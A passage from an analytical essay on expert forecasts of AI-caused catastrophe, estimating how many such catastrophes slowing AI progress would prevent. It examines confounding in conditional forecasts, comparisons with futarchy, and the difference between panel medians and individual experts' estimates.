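On these estimates, two futures in 100 end in catastrophe with slow progress and ten with rapid progress. If both of the two are among the ten, they end in catastrophe at either speed, and the other eight make up the time-sensitive band. If neither is, slowing down prevents all ten catastrophes but causes two new ones, and all ten futures belong to the band. The band is therefore between 8% and 10% of futures. At least 90% of futures would turn out the same at either speed or better with rapid progress.

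The same band is much larger when measured as a share of the risk under rapid progress. At least eight of the ten catastrophes under rapid progress would not have happened under slow progress. In general, the minimum share is 1 − *S*/*F*, so it depends only on the ratio of the two risks. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough for legal responsibility, since at least half of the cases among exposed people would then be due to the exposure. Here the risk is five times as high, so if rapid progress did lead to a catastrophe, the chance that slower progress would have prevented it would be at least 80%.

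These figures leave out disasters that have nothing to do with AI, although advanced AI might prevent some of them. The panel's medians for a catastrophe from any cause are 15% under rapid progress and, by the earlier calculation, nearly 7% under slow progress. This puts the band between about 8% and 15% of futures, with at least 55% of the risk under rapid progress inside it. The range is wider because counting every cause adds ways for slower progress to do harm, such as a war that a superintelligence would have prevented, which counts towards *r*.

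### The band on Lifland's estimates

Lifland put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and 45% if it arrives after 2060. In 100 possible futures, 60 would end badly with an early AGI and 45 with a late one. Those numbers add up to 105, so at least five futures must end badly either way, and at most 45 can. The time-sensitive band, meaning the futures that end badly with an early AGI but not a late one, is therefore between 15% and 55% of all futures, or between a quarter and eleven-twelfths of the risk from an early AGI.

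His written reasons help narrow this range. His 50% chance of success included 10% for futures where alignment is fairly easy and 20% for futures that need strong governance. These shares are averages over all his arrival dates, so they match the four groups only roughly.

The band could be 55% only if no future were safe at both speeds, but Lifland thought timing probably doesn't matter much where alignment is easy. If all of those futures are safe at either speed, *e* is at least 10% and the band is at most 45%. A 45% band would still require delay to cause a catastrophe in 30% of all futures, far more than his comments suggest. His main worry about delay, less cooperative leaders, applied to the futures that need strong governance. If delay caused a catastrophe in all of those futures and no others, *r* would be 20% and the band 35%. He thought delay would help slightly on balance even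 in those futures, so the band is probably well below 35% and may be close to 15%.

Other forecasts by arrival date give quite different bands. The first row of the table compares rapid and slow progress, and the other rows compare AGI in the late 2020s with AGI after 2060.

| Forecast | Fast | Slow | Size of the band | Minimum share of the fast risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 2% | 8% to 10% | 80% |
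| Katja Grace | 12% | 4% | 8% to 12% | 67% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 15% | 35% to 50% | 70% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% | 28% | 25% to 53% | 47% |
| Lifland | 60% | 45% | 15% to 55% | 25% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 50% | 40% to 50% | 44% |

Lifland's band is larger than the panel's, because his covers at least 15% of futures and the panel's covers at most 10%. He may attribute a much smaller share of the danger to speed than the panel does, though. Kokotajlo's answers imply a band of at least 40%, but they also imply that at least 40% of futures end in catastrophe no matter when AGI arrives.

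These are delays of more than 30 years. If AGI were delayed only from the late 2020s to the 2030s, Lifland's minimum would fall from 15% to 5% and Grace's from 8% to 1%. The Metaculus minimum would still be 22%, because most of the decline in risk in those figures comes in the first decade.

### Why preferences don't measure the band

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers preferred slower progress. Because that figure is a share of people rather than a probability, it is not the researchers' estimate of the band's size.

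In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, all think that *r* is zero. Thirty-five put the band at 1% of futures and want slower progress because they think even a small reduction in risk is worth the wait. The other 65 put it at 20% but want AI to cure diseases soon. The survey would show that 35% want slower progress, and the average estimate of the band would be about 13%. If the two groups swapped their estimates but kept their preferences, the survey result would be the same, but the average would be below 8%.

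Someone who cares only about catastrophe and delayed benefits prefers slower progress only when the net risk it avoids, *h* − *r*, multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe, is greater than the loss from waiting. Her preference therefore depends on the band, but also on how many catastrophes slowing would cause, how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be, and how much she thinks would be lost by waiting. If she also cares about jobs or deepfakes, her answer is even less informative about the band, because she could then want slower progress even if the band were zero.

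A person can have a very large band and still prefer speed. Lena, an imaginary researcher, cares only about how long people alive today will live. She borrows Bostrom's assumptions that these people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives safely. She thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of killing everyone if it arrives now and a 10% chance if it arrives in 20 years, and that delay never causes a catastrophe. Her band is therefore 30% of all futures, which is three-quarters of the risk of immediate arrival.

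If superintelligence arrives now, Lena expects people to live another 840 years on average, which is 60% of 1,400. If it arrives in 20 years, about 39% of them will have died by then, assuming that one person in 40 dies each year. The other 61% have a 90% chance of a safe arrival. Including the years people live while they wait, the average is about 780. Lena therefore prefers that it arrive now, although she thinks the delay would prevent three out of four catastrophes. She would prefer to wait if the same reduction in risk took less than about 17 years.

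With the panel's 10% and 2%, someone who reasoned like Lena would accept a delay of only about three and a half years. With the same band, she would accept about 12 years if she expected safe superintelligence to raise the average remaining lifespan to 60 years instead of 1,400. Both calculations assume that a catastrophe kills everyone, which exaggerates the harm in most of the panel's catastrophes and so makes delay look better.

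Bostrom's model also shows that a wide band does not always justify a long delay, because the best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. It is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, a short wait captures most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile.

Someone who cares about future generations may reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities. Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. On that view, even Grace's smallest band would justify a very long wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the support for haste in Bostrom's 2026 paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom also reports that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading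 advocate of reducing existential risk.

### From a forecast to the effect of slowing

All the lower limits so far assume that *S* is the risk that would remain if somebody slowed AI down. But the panel's 2% is the risk in futures where progress turned out to be slow for any reason, and those futures may differ in other ways from one where progress was rapid until a government slowed it.

Let *S\** be the risk that would remain in the otherwise rapid futures if somebody slowed them down. If slowing never causes a catastrophe, the band makes up a fraction *F* − *S\** of those futures. Using *S\** instead of *S* changes the band's share of the risk by (*S* − *S\**)/*F*, and Tian and Pearl give a general formula for this kind of correction. The panel's 10% needs no such correction because it already describes the rapid futures.

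| Risk left after slowing a rapid future (*S\**) | Minimum size of the band | Minimum share of the rapid risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 2%, as in the panel's slow scenario | 8% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 8% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The upper limit is 10% in every row because the band can't contain more catastrophes than rapid progress causes. The lower limit is much less certain, and it is more likely to be too high than too low. Risk can't be negative, so *S\** can be at most two percentage points below the panel's 2%, but it can be far above that figure.

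The most important reason the gap between the panel's two numbers could be larger than the band is that slow progress may be a sign that powerful AI is hard to build. In an extreme case, AI is easy to build in half of all futures, progress there is always rapid, and the risk is 10%. In the other half, AI is hard to build, progress is always slow, and the risk is 2%. Deliberately changing the speed would not change the risk in either half. A forecaster who believed this would give the panel's two numbers, but her band would be zero.

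Few experts can believe anything so extreme, since panellists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But many probably thought slow progress up to 2030 would make AGI less likely this century. A treaty would not make AGI harder to build in the same way, so the forecasts probably overstate how much of the risk a treaty could remove.

### The argument about betting markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same problem in futarchy, the proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the case in 2015 with an imaginary society that makes the wrong decision by following its betting markets. The dispute became livelier in 2025, when Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, replied.

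In one of Dynomight's examples, the chair of Tesla's board is considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think any replacement would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage the company. Traders therefore expect a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though they think the firing itself would raise it.

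Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such distortions occur but thinks people can avoid them. He argues that they arise when new information appears after traders have set a price, and the decision-maker then uses it. He would let people with inside knowledge trade, and announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, so that the price already reflects whatever the decision-maker knows.

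An experiment by Bolton Bailey shows how strong the effect can be. Traders bet on two coins, and the organiser would flip only the one with the higher price and refund all bets on the other. The first coin had a 60% chance of heads. The second was a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always landed heads and a 41% chance that it always landed tails. Traders knew that, a day before the market closed, they would learn which kind it was. They bid its price far above the first coin's, because they would get their money back if it turned out to always land tails. The distortion disappeared once they learned which kind it was.

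AI progress fits the order Hanson warns about. The panellists gave their forecasts in mid-2026. Between then and 2030, researchers will learn how hard the next advances are, and governments will learn how dangerous the systems are and whether rivals will cooperate. What they learn will affect the speed of progress. Hanson's remedies cannot be used here because no single person decides that speed at an announced moment.

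A deliberate slowdown can bias a forecast in the same way as the trick coin, which traders paid for expecting the organiser to flip it only if it was a good one. If governments slow AI only after they have found a reliable way to catch cheats, slowing will work in most of the slow futures. A forecast for those futures would make slowing look better than it would be without such a system, so the estimate of *h* would be too large for a slowdown tried in less favourable conditions.

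Unusually good relations between the great powers could have a similar effect, but the panel's answers show little sign that many experts assumed them. If they had, the estimated risk from causes other than AI should have been lower under slow progress, but it was about 5% in both scenarios.

A slowdown can also be a bad sign. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a bailout before a possible economic crisis. The bailout might help, but traders would take its approval as confirmation that a crisis was coming, and so expect worse results with it than without it. The article also gives the example of a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but traders might expect a country that approved it to be prosperous.

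Governments might likewise slow AI only after a frightening accident, or because relations had broken down and they were sabotaging each other's labs. The slow futures would then be dangerous for reasons other than their slowness, and the forecasts would understate *h*. Correcting for this can change the panel's medians by at most two points, but it could matter a great deal for forecasters who see a high risk even with a late AGI. Kokotajlo's estimates by arrival date imply a band of at least 40%, but he was partly thinking of strange futures, such as a long ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. His later estimates of the risk with and without a negotiated slowdown differ by 58 to 69 points, though part of that difference comes from the plan's other safety measures.

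An AI catastrophe before 2030 might itself cause slow progress by destroying the industry. This would also make slow progress look more dangerous than it is, but the effect on the panel's figures is tiny. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress, so such futures can account for at most 0.08 percentage points of the 2%.

### Choosing the speed by lottery

Making decisions at random would remove the distortion, because a random choice carries no information about the world. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that traders would still price the other 95% of decisions, so deciding 5% of cases at random would remove only about 5% of the distortion.

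A survey can avoid this difficulty by using an imaginary lottery. The organisers could ask panellists to suppose that a coin flip in 2027 decides whether an enforceable limit on AI development takes effect, and then to estimate the risk after each result. Because the two scenarios would differ only in the limit, the difference between the answers would be the limit's estimated effect.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of people in work. They asked this both without assuming any particular speed of AI progress and under a rapid scenario much like the panel's. Asking experts a similar question about catastrophe would give a better estimate of *h* − *r* than comparing scenarios does.

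No later event can confirm both halves of such a comparison. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for conditions that people can later observe from forecasts for conditions that never occur. It gives climate projections under different levels of air pollution as an example of conditional forecasts. Climate scientists can at least change the pollution level in a physical model, hold everything else fixed and see how the temperature changes. AI forecasters have no comparable model, so they have to do this in their heads.

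### Catastrophes after the deadline

If a question ends in 2100, a catastrophe that slowing postpones to 2110 counts as prevented, so that future falls in the time-sensitive band. The estimate of *h* is therefore too large as a measure of how many catastrophes slowing would prevent altogether.

The panel's figures give a rough idea of how much risk slow progress could merely delay until after 2100. Under rapid progress, the median risk rises from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. If slow progress simply moved every catastrophe back by 20 years, the risk by 2100 would equal the rapid-progress risk by 2080, about 8%, and the other two points would fall after 2100. With a 40-year delay, about four points would. Subtracting these from the minimum band of 8% leaves 6% or 4%.

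The two corrections overlap, so subtracting both in full would be wrong. Hard-to-build AI lowers the risk by 2100 partly because it moves the danger into the next century. Lifland's question had no end date, so his minimum of 15% doesn't need this correction, but the Metaculus minimum may, because that question ends in 2125.

### Medians and individual experts

The four-way division describes one person's beliefs, but the panel's 10% and 2% are medians from a large group, so the band they imply may differ from a typical member's. Suppose the panel had three experts.

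| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| Second expert | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Third expert | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 0 |

The medians match the real panel's and differ by eight points. But two of the three experts think speed doesn't affect the overall risk, so the median difference is zero. The error can also go the other way. If the experts' risks instead went from 1% to 10%, from 2% to 20%, and from 9% to 9%, the medians would be the same but the median difference would be nine points. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether 8% is too high or too low for the typical expert's minimum band.

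The size of the band may vary widely between panellists. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Experts who assumed the same scenario still gave very different forecasts. If the same is true of catastrophe, some panellists may have a band close to zero while others have one of 30% or more.

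Averages would avoid the arithmetical problem, because the difference between two averages always equals the average difference. However, a few very high answers could dominate them. The Forecasting Research Institute could also calculate each panellist's own limits and publish their distribution. It already has the answers it needs, since it used each person's forecasts to calculate the share of catastrophic risk they attributed to AI.
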